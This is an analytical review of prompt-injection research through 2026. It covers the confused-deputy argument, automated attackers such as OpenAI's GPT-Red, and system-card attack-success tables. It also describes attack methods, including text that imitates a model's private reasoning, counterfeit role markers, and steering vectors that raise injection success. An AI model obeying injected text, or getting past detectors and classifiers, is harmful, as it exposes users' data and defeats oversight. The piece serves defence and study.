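On 8 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection. The argument has three steps:

1. A language model only predicts the next token, so unlike a database it has no built-in difference between instructions and data. Training, detectors and markings can only try to add one on top.
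2. A model with tools is therefore an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot fix a language model in the same way.
3. Designers should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and use deterministic limits to contain the damage.

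David C, citing a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, writes that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no tool that a stranger should not control. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. For a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

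David C feared that companies were about to repeat with AI the mistake that had led to SQL injection attacks. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

### From present models to future ones

Limiting the damage is good advice for any component that sometimes fails, whatever the reason. The claim that language models are inherently confusable is less certain to hold for future models. David C wrote about "current" models and said that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, which is weaker than saying it cannot be.

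Next-token prediction describes what a model outputs and doesn't determine how well the model can use information about a text's source. Models have no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet they nearly always answer in the language the user wants. This shows that a learned distinction can be dependable in ordinary use. The comparison is imperfect, because few people are searching for text that would make a model switch languages.

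Pant and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in 2026, but their theorem covers only systems that meet three conditions. The network processes trusted and untrusted text together, nothing in it permanently enforces the distinction between them, and the network itself makes important decisions, such as whether to call a tool. The theorem does not apply to a system in which ordinary software outside the network authorises each tool call, even if that system uses one of today's models.

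Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, the attacks that led chip makers to mark memory as data. Researchers knew of the problem in the 1970s, but containing it took about three decades. Compilers gained a warning mechanism in 1998, AMD added the hardware fix in 2003, and newer programming languages eliminated the bug. This history gives some reason to expect that language models will get better architectures, but that these will take time.

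*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Suppose that a rewriting function D leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Let z be a prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be safe prompts that get closer and closer to z. Then

D(z) = lim D(xₙ) = lim xₙ = z

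The defence must pass z to the model unchanged, so it cannot make every output safe. This holds for any model, including future ones. But z is only a borderline case, and the proof does not cover a system that may refuse or redirect some prompts.

By July 2026, Schneier still considered it impossible to prevent prompt injection "in the general case", but he noted that AI companies were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A Nonny Bunny objected again, saying that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks and that other architectures seemed possible.

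The forged refund approval described by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is a clearer problem for future models, because neither greater intelligence nor separate channels will enable an agent to tell whether the approval is real. The agent could, however, ask the head of department. But the forgery deceives the agent with a false claim, and none of these arguments shows that future models must keep obeying commands in text they were only meant to read.

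### OpenAI's comparison with scams

On 22 December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to the scams that people face online and said that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The same post announced an update to Atlas, its browser agent, and described the method behind it:

1. An attacking model, itself a frontier model, writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses these to revise the injection, usually over several rounds.
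3. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacking model for success, so it improves with practice.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the attacks that still work, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. Then the search begins again.

The attacking model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and some of its strategies had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. It has an advantage over outside attackers because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI had already released the retrained agent to all Atlas users.

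This is close to the kind of training that had worked for image recognition. StruQ's training used examples prepared in advance, whereas OpenAI keeps looking for attacks that beat the latest version. The failures Nasr and colleagues found in StruQ and Meta SecAlign therefore do not show that OpenAI's method will fail.

OpenAI's two expectations, that prompt injection will never be fully solved and that the risk can fall a great deal, are compatible. Suppose that each round of retraining halved the attack success rate. After *n* rounds it would be

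pₙ = p₀ / 2ⁿ

A rate of 10% would fall to about 0.01% after ten rounds but never reach zero. Real progress may be less steady, and outside attackers will have better models too. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell from its post how much the retraining helped.

The comparison with scams also suggests thinking about what attackers earn. If a successful attack is worth *G* to the attacker and each attempt costs *c*, attacking pays on average only when

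p × G > c

For example, an attacker who hopes to steal $1,000 and spends $1 per attempt loses money once *p* falls below 0.1%. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks more difficult and costly, which would lower *p* and raise *c*. But bulk email is so cheap that an attack with a tiny success rate could still be profitable, as ordinary spam is.

Training against injections can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant tasks that allowed it only to read messages, then showed it emails claiming it had permission to reply. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply 54.0% of the time. Meta SecAlign, the same model with training against injections, did so 88.2% of the time. In another test, the assistant had to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the emails the attackers wanted, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections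 and Meta SecAlign only 54.6%. These results concern a different training method from OpenAI's, but they show that a developer needs to test more than whether attacks succeed.

OpenAI recommended that users supplement the model's defenses by keeping the agent logged out of accounts where possible, checking its confirmation requests, and giving it specific tasks instead of telling it to read the inbox and do whatever seems necessary.

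### Claude Opus 4.5 by number of attempts

A month earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had described the model as the company's most robust so far and reported tests with Shade, an adaptive attack system from Gray Swan. Shade combines automated search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human attackers. The table gives Shade's success rates against Opus 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5, with no safeguards outside the model. Extended thinking means that the model reasons for longer before it acts.

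| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

This was a large improvement within one model family against an adaptive attacker. It came from changes to the model, without separate channels.

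The zeros for computer use are limited evidence of robustness. All the rates at 200 attempts in that test are multiples of one-fourteenth, so there were probably only 14 scenarios. If attacks could succeed in 19% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 14 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Anthropic said that the model had saturated the test and that the company would develop stronger attacks.

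The average success rate per attempt can also be misleading. With standard thinking, 0.7% of attempts at computer use succeeded, but in four of the 14 scenarios (28.6%), an attack succeeded within 200 attempts. If the successes were spread evenly over those four, about 2.5% of attempts worked in each. An attacker who could choose one of those scenarios would succeed at that higher rate.

Opus 4.5 did less well on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks collected from a public competition, many of which had worked on several models. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 92.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the launch chart that Willison reproduced under the heading "Still susceptible to prompt injection". Even the most resistant of the three models was therefore far from secure against an attacker who could keep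 trying.

To test browsing, Anthropic built an attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. It succeeded in 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, and in 1.4% after Anthropic added new safeguards, including a better detector. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8% without the new safeguards and 1.9% with them. In this test, adding the safeguards reduced the success rate more than switching to the newer model did. The safeguards may work less well against attacks designed specifically to get past them, like those Nasr and colleagues used against other detectors.

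Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The results nevertheless contributed to its decision to move its browser extension from research preview to beta and open it to all Max plan subscribers.

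## March 2026: Evidence that models judge the source of text by its style

A model may ignore an injected command because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Only a model that recognises the source will also ignore an unfamiliar kind of command. In March 2026, Ye and colleagues gave evidence, later presented at the machine learning conference ICML, that models often get the source wrong because they infer it largely from the text's style, even when the role tag indicates a different source.

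Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model judges the source of text by its style. If a command in a web page reads like a message from the user, the model may give it the user's authority, even though the command arrived under a tool tag.

### Measuring which role a model assigns

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to find out what information they contain. If h(t) is the model's internal state at token *t*, a role probe calculates the probability of each role *r* as

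P(r | h(t)) = exp(w(r)·h(t) + b(r)) / Σ over all roles s of exp(w(s)·h(t) + b(s))

where the vectors w and numbers b are learned. The roles are system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its visible answer. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role Userness.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and put a copy of each passage under every role tag. The copies were otherwise identical, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. In ordinary conversations, user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn either feature.

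They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. The model's private reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role with the correct tags, and 83% with every tag removed. When the whole conversation was under user tags, it scored 85% again, and its Userness was only 2%. Although the probes had learned to detect tags, the style of the text produced nearly the same internal state without the right tag.

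A larger test put user messages from 200 conversations under tool tags, as happens when an attacker hides a user-like command in a web page.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

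The tags had some effect, but much less than style did. If the tags had determined the role, Userness under tool tags would have been close to zero.

### Text that imitates the model's own reasoning

A reasoning model normally acts on the conclusions of its private reasoning without rechecking them. Ye and colleagues therefore tested whether models would treat outside text the same way if it was written in the style of that reasoning. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

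Their best-known result comes from a jailbreaking test, in which the harmful request was in the user's own message. The models complied with 0% to 4% of the 313 requests when given the plain request or a standard jailbreak. With imitated reasoning added, the average compliance rate rose to about 60%. The rate was over 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

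In a separate test of indirect prompt injection, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Across 100 pages, the command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested.

Absurd justifications for complying succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), which suggests that the models did not evaluate the justifications as claims from an outside source.

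To test whether style was responsible, Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite each passage in more ordinary language while keeping its argument. The average success rate in the jailbreaking test fell from 61% to 10%. Normalising the sentence structure alone cut success to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic phrase cut it to 42%. These last two results are less certain than the overall fall, because Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% starting point matches the average for all the models and not the rate of over 80% reported for that one.

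### Does the perceived role cause obedience?

The restyling experiment shows that style affects whether a model obeys text. Ye and colleagues also claim that it does so by changing the role the model assigns to the text. Their main evidence that this happens in ordinary prompt injection comes from 1,000 attempts on an agent running gpt-oss-20b. They put the same command in 212 templates, some of which labelled it as coming from the user, a tool or the assistant. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

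This could simply mean that some declarations make better attacks. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a model that also takes account of the declared role:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01·U + d

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *U* is the command's Userness, and *d* is 0.84 if the template declares the user role, −0.64 if it declares a tool and 0 if it declares the assistant. For a command presented as tool output, the formula gives a 10% chance of success at a Userness of 0.1 and 69% at 0.6. Userness therefore predicted success even among templates that declared the same role.

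A template could still have changed the probe's reading and the model's behaviour separately. In the summer of 2026 Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. The results went in the same direction, but Mogford questioned the explanation. The probe's reading might predict the model's behaviour even if changing what the probe measures would not change that behaviour.

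Mogford tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal states while leaving the text unchanged. Pushing the states toward the reasoning role barely changed how often the model complied with 16 harmful requests. But a vector designed specifically to change compliance barely changed it either, so the method was too weak to show whether Ye and colleagues were right.

A stronger method, activation patching, replaced the internal states for the imitated reasoning with those for the restyled version. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford concluded that it was still unclear whether role confusion was the cause, though two observations were some evidence against it. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and restyled texts lay outside the directions the probes read, and the probe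 was no longer predictive among texts of the same style.

In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe's direction measures the perceived role but is not necessarily what the model acts on. Early steering experiments by Ye and colleagues had looked good but had not proved robust. The causal claim rests instead on an argument that economists use when they can't control a variable directly:

1. The experimenter changes only the template, so the command itself cannot explain the difference in obedience.
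2. The probe reads the internal state before the model writes anything, so obedience cannot have caused the reading.
3. Any hidden common cause would have to respond to real role tags, respond to false declarations and affect obedience. In charlescye's view, that would just be the perceived role under another name.

The last step is the weakest, because a declaration might change what the probe measures and separately make the model obey. Charlescye conceded that the restyling experiment is harder to interpret than the template experiment, since rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

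Another group then got steering to work on gpt-oss-20b. They took a web page with a hidden command and made two versions, one declaring that the command came from the user and the other that it came from a tool. They averaged the model's internal states over the command in each version and subtracted:

v = (average state when declared as user) − (average state when declared as tool)

Adding *v* to the states for the tool version raised attack success from almost 0% to nearly 80% as the strength increased. Subtracting it from the states for the user version reduced success to almost nothing. A random vector did not have the same effect. The text was the same in every run, and there were 50 runs at each strength.

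This is the best evidence so far that the perceived role affects obedience, at least for commands that imitate a user. But it comes from only one model, and *v* may include other differences between the two declarations. The experiment also didn't cover imitated reasoning, which Mogford had tried to steer.

Two studies from October 2026 complicate this evidence. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) identified a direction inside small open models that separates commands the user wants carried out from commands that are only material to read. Correcting the model along this direction hardly changed the attack success rate in a simulated Slack workspace, which was 34.6% without correction. Correcting it along a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks lowered the rate to 21.2%. A signal about the source can therefore be easy to read inside a model without being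 useful for controlling the model's behaviour.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal measurements on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, both newer open models. An adapted role probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with scores of 0.82 and 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored lower on failed attacks, at 0.63 and 0.76, so the link between perceived role and attack success also appears in these models. But a measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, so role confusion may be only part of the explanation.

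### Gaps that more training may leave

If models learn to judge roles by style in pretraining, as charlescye suspects, later safety training may leave gaps. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception. Schneier (2026) highlighted this conclusion in June in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*.

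In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested what such training does. They distinguish two clues that an attacker can imitate. One is the content of a message, including its style, and the other is the structure around it, such as the markers that open and close it. A model could in principle always tell a fake marker from a real one, because the fake reaches the model as ordinary characters.

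The researchers trained a tiny transformer in stages that mimic a real model's training. After it had learned to hold labelled conversations, it identified roles by content and misclassified text that imitated a user's style. Training against those imitations made it resist them, but it then began to treat counterfeit markers as real. Fine-tuning a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, also had narrow effects. Training against misleading content gave it little protection against counterfeit markers, and training against the markers gave it none against misleading content.

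Edelman and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation. They designed a two-layer transformer with a setting, η, that determines how much counterfeit markers count. They proved that when η is 0, the network identifies the true role in every conversation up to a fixed length, whatever the attacker writes in a message. When η is 1, an attacker can choose which role it identifies. But if a conversation contains no counterfeit markers, the network produces the same result at both settings, so training on such conversations does not favor the safe setting.

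The proof also shows that accurate role perception is possible, even in a very small network. Ye and colleagues found that existing models had learned an unreliable way to distinguish privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026) had read their work as confirming that models cannot make this distinction, which is more than the experiments show. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome this weakness if their training includes enough examples of it, but they consider this solution brittle because the model may learn another rule that fails on the next attack.

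### A reliable signal that models underuse

These results complicate the case for in-model separation, because models judge source by style even though attackers already cannot forge role tags. A model given a clearer signal, such as ASIDE's rotated embeddings, can still rely on style if style predicts the role almost perfectly in training. Developers would probably have to train it on many examples in which style and source conflict, and reward it for following the source.

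The software around a model can always identify which text came from a tool, and Edelman and colleagues found a way to use this information without relying on the model to do so. They trained role probes to read which role the model had assigned to each token, then flagged any tool output that the model treated as coming from the user. Probes trained on conversations made of random tokens separated clean examples from successful impersonations almost perfectly, even for kinds of attack they had not been trained on. The method needs access to the model's internal states and detects only attacks that impersonate another role.

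Role confusion matters less for system-level separation, since the privileged model in a system such as CaMeL never reads the untrusted text.

### How far newer models share the weakness

Ye and colleagues probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their internal measurements apply most directly to models that a business might run cheaply on its own hardware. Size alone may not make models more resistant, since larger models did no better in a later test, inspired by the paper, of 42 models. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted imitated reasoning.

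They thought these models seemed to discount text that resembled reasoning, including their own reasoning, and had not learned to perceive roles correctly. Charlescye suspected heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their reasoning, so that it predicts their behavior less well. This was an impression from using the models, and nobody had measured the effect.

Edelman and colleagues tested newer closed models with text that imitated both the style of a user's message and the markers around it. They used harmful or unwanted tasks from AgentDojo's office scenarios. As a control, they had the user ask for the same tasks directly, because a model may refuse a task no matter who requests it.

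| Model | Injected rate as a share of the user's rate | Completed when injected | Completed when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Opus 5 completed few of these tasks, but it was about as likely to complete one for an impostor as for the real user. So attackers had a low success rate because the model declined the tasks themselves, not because it recognised who had asked. On harmless tasks, which the models had no such reason to decline, the same kind of attack succeeded over 95% of the time against every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

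The models did not all make the same mistakes when Edelman and colleagues asked them whether a passage had come from a tool. Counterfeit markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content.

In these tests, the injected text reached the model with no characters altered, an advantage that many real systems would not give an attacker. AgentDojo's usual formatting of tool results alters special characters, and with that formatting the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and still altered the special characters, injected tasks on Opus 5 succeeded 83.6% as often as the user's own requests.

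## Spring and summer 2026: Frontier models become hard to inject

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and invited readers of Hacker News to make it leak a secret. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as its model. The secret was in a file, and about 15 lines of instructions told the model never to reveal the file's contents or run commands from an email. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Some senders posed as administrators or auditors, and one sent 20 variations in four minutes. By June, when Willison wrote about the challenge, some 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secret.

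Fiu was easier to defend than an ordinary email assistant. Its instructions named the file the attackers wanted. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most of the attacks were single attempts, and Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Irarrázaval also thought the attacks probably failed because the model was so capable.

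Opus 4.6 had resisted thousands of emails from the public, but it did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for the model, also published in February. In that setting, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

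### Opus 5 in three settings

Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 on 24 July. Anthropic tested the model and three others against attackers in three settings:

- In coding, Gray Swan's Shade system had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Shade had practised on the same scenarios, but against earlier models.
- In computer use, Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic optimised it directly against those scenarios.
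- In browsing, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) supplied the attacks. There were 129 environments, with ten attempts in each.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one success.

| Model | Coding (40), no safeguards | Coding, safeguards | Computer use (14), no safeguards | Computer use, safeguards | Browser (129), no safeguards | Browser, safeguards |
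|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, even with no safeguards outside the model. In browsing, vulnerable scenarios fell from 81 to 11. This is strong evidence that a company can make a model much harder to inject without giving it separate channels.

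But the most widely reported result, zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, depended on safeguards as well as the model. The Decoder noted that it came from Anthropic's own software. The safeguards, called auto mode, use detectors to scan each tool result before the model acts on it and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 81 to one, so the zero is mostly evidence about the safeguards.

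Two layers can achieve much more than one if they fail independently. If an injection fools the model with probability *p*, the detectors miss it with probability m₁ and the classifier allows the resulting action with probability m₂, then the attack succeeds with probability

p × m₁ × m₂

Opus 5's measured attack success rate is 3.7%, so adding two layers that each miss one attack in ten would reduce it to 0.037% if the layers fail independently. Anthropic designed them to do so by having one check what comes in and the other what goes out. An attacker who can test against the whole system may still find text that gets past both, as Nasr and colleagues did with single detectors in 2025. Both layers are trained to detect attacks, and neither separates instructions from data, so the result supports the view that training can be enough, but not the stronger view that the model is enough without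 other layers.

The browser results also weaken the argument that resistance comes with general capability. Mythos 5 is a stronger model than Sonnet 5, yet when neither had safeguards, attackers succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A difference in how Anthropic trained the two models probably explains the gap, though the system card doesn't identify it.

All of the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 were in a single scenario, where about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%.

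These tests are harsher than real life in some ways and gentler in others. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the coding attacker had learned from older models, so its 0.56% success rate may understate what an attacker trained against Opus 5 could do. Anthropic had also paid members of the public to attack earlier models, but it was still setting up that contest for Opus 5 when it published the card.

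### Why the figures do not form one trend

Only results from the same test, such as those in the table above, can show whether one model is more robust than another. The coding results in successive system cards vary widely. With extended thinking, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Opus 4.5, 0% against Opus 4.6, 7.03% against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The jump at Opus 4.8 is more likely due to a stronger attacker than to a less robust model. Anthropic had promised to develop a stronger attacker after Opus 4.5 did so well on the computer-use test.

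Gray Swan's benchmarks changed too. The 4.7% single-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 came from an older benchmark, which Anthropic stopped reporting because its models had nearly perfect scores. The 0.2% for Opus 5 comes from a replacement built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. In a public competition, people looked for injections that would cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money, in 28 scenarios. The benchmark uses 1,130 of those attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

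These are the success rates within 15 attempts on the new benchmark:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The models rank quite differently here than in the browser test. Sonnet 5 had the best browser score of the four Claude models without safeguards, but the worst score here. Mythos 5 nearly matched Opus 5 here but did about eight times worse in the browser. A company choosing a model for a browser agent would learn little from this benchmark, and the browser test would be little help in choosing a model for the tasks tested here.

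Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public interfaces, which may have included safeguards. This makes the Claude models' lead more impressive. But the benchmark is static, so it does not measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark of malicious GitHub issues on which coding agents did much worse. Attackers hid instructions in places such as issue descriptions, comments, PDF attachments and external websites. Across 4,176 runs, 66.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% for Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model released before those in the tables. Attacks that tried to make the agent install a harmful component succeeded 96.6% of the time.

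Vaughan concludes that the model matters more than the software around it. However, the rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was also 41.1%, so Sonnet 4.6 may have run only in Claude Code. If it did, the test could not separate the model's effect from the agent software's. The models were also older than the best ones available that summer. Still, fixing bugs reported by strangers is ordinary work for a coding agent, and these success rates are far higher than those in the system cards.

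### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models on injections generated by GPT-Red, a model it had first trained to attack other models. The method extends the one OpenAI used for its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a real failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

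Rewarding the defenders for finishing their tasks discourages them from becoming safe by refusing everything. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of an earlier public competition, where it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. Human attackers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

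OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resistance to known injection attacks, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors to other apps | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

The connector test is saturated. The second test uses stronger attacks, and scores on it rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol. The attacks in both tests were known in advance, so GPT-Red is the more useful test. OpenAI added its results to the card in August.

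OpenAI emphasised that Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to get around the developer's instructions and no third party is involved. GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which came through tools, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If attempts were independent, a 3.77% rate would give an attacker a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

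Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three, did slightly better than Sol against GPT-Red but more than twice as badly on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI had trained all three against GPT-Red's attacks, whereas the Gray Swan attacks came from people. The smaller models may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack without learning as much about injection in general, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

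The training did reduce a weakness related to role confusion. GPT-Red's precursor had found attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, much like those of Ye and colleagues. OpenAI reports that the precursor's attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. A rate just under 10% would still be high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

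### Auto mode becomes the default

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode, initially a research preview, in which a classifier makes these decisions instead. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

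Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that asking users for approval gave little protection, because they approved 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Among testers who had already received more than 50 requests, about 5% did. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

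This test covered dangerous commands from any cause, including the agent's own mistakes. To test prompt injection specifically, Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs. It prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, faced the same attacks.

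| Model and mode | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each |
| The same models, no safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no permission checks | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The attacks were strong enough to work on a frontier model, since 19.03% is about 137 successes in 720 attempts, but nobody had adapted them to auto mode. The test also couldn't show how much protection auto mode adds for these models, because they blocked nearly everything without it. An average of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

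Anthropic's staff made bolder claims than the article did. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had said in an interview with Willison (2026) that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for the three conditions that make data theft possible. Boris Cherny had written in July that the model, detectors and auto mode together cut the attack success rate to "~0", according to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. The article says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

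### What zero successes can prove

A test with no successes does not show that the true success rate, *p*, is zero. Since *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, statisticians usually look for the largest *p* at which such a lucky result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

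p ≈ 3/n

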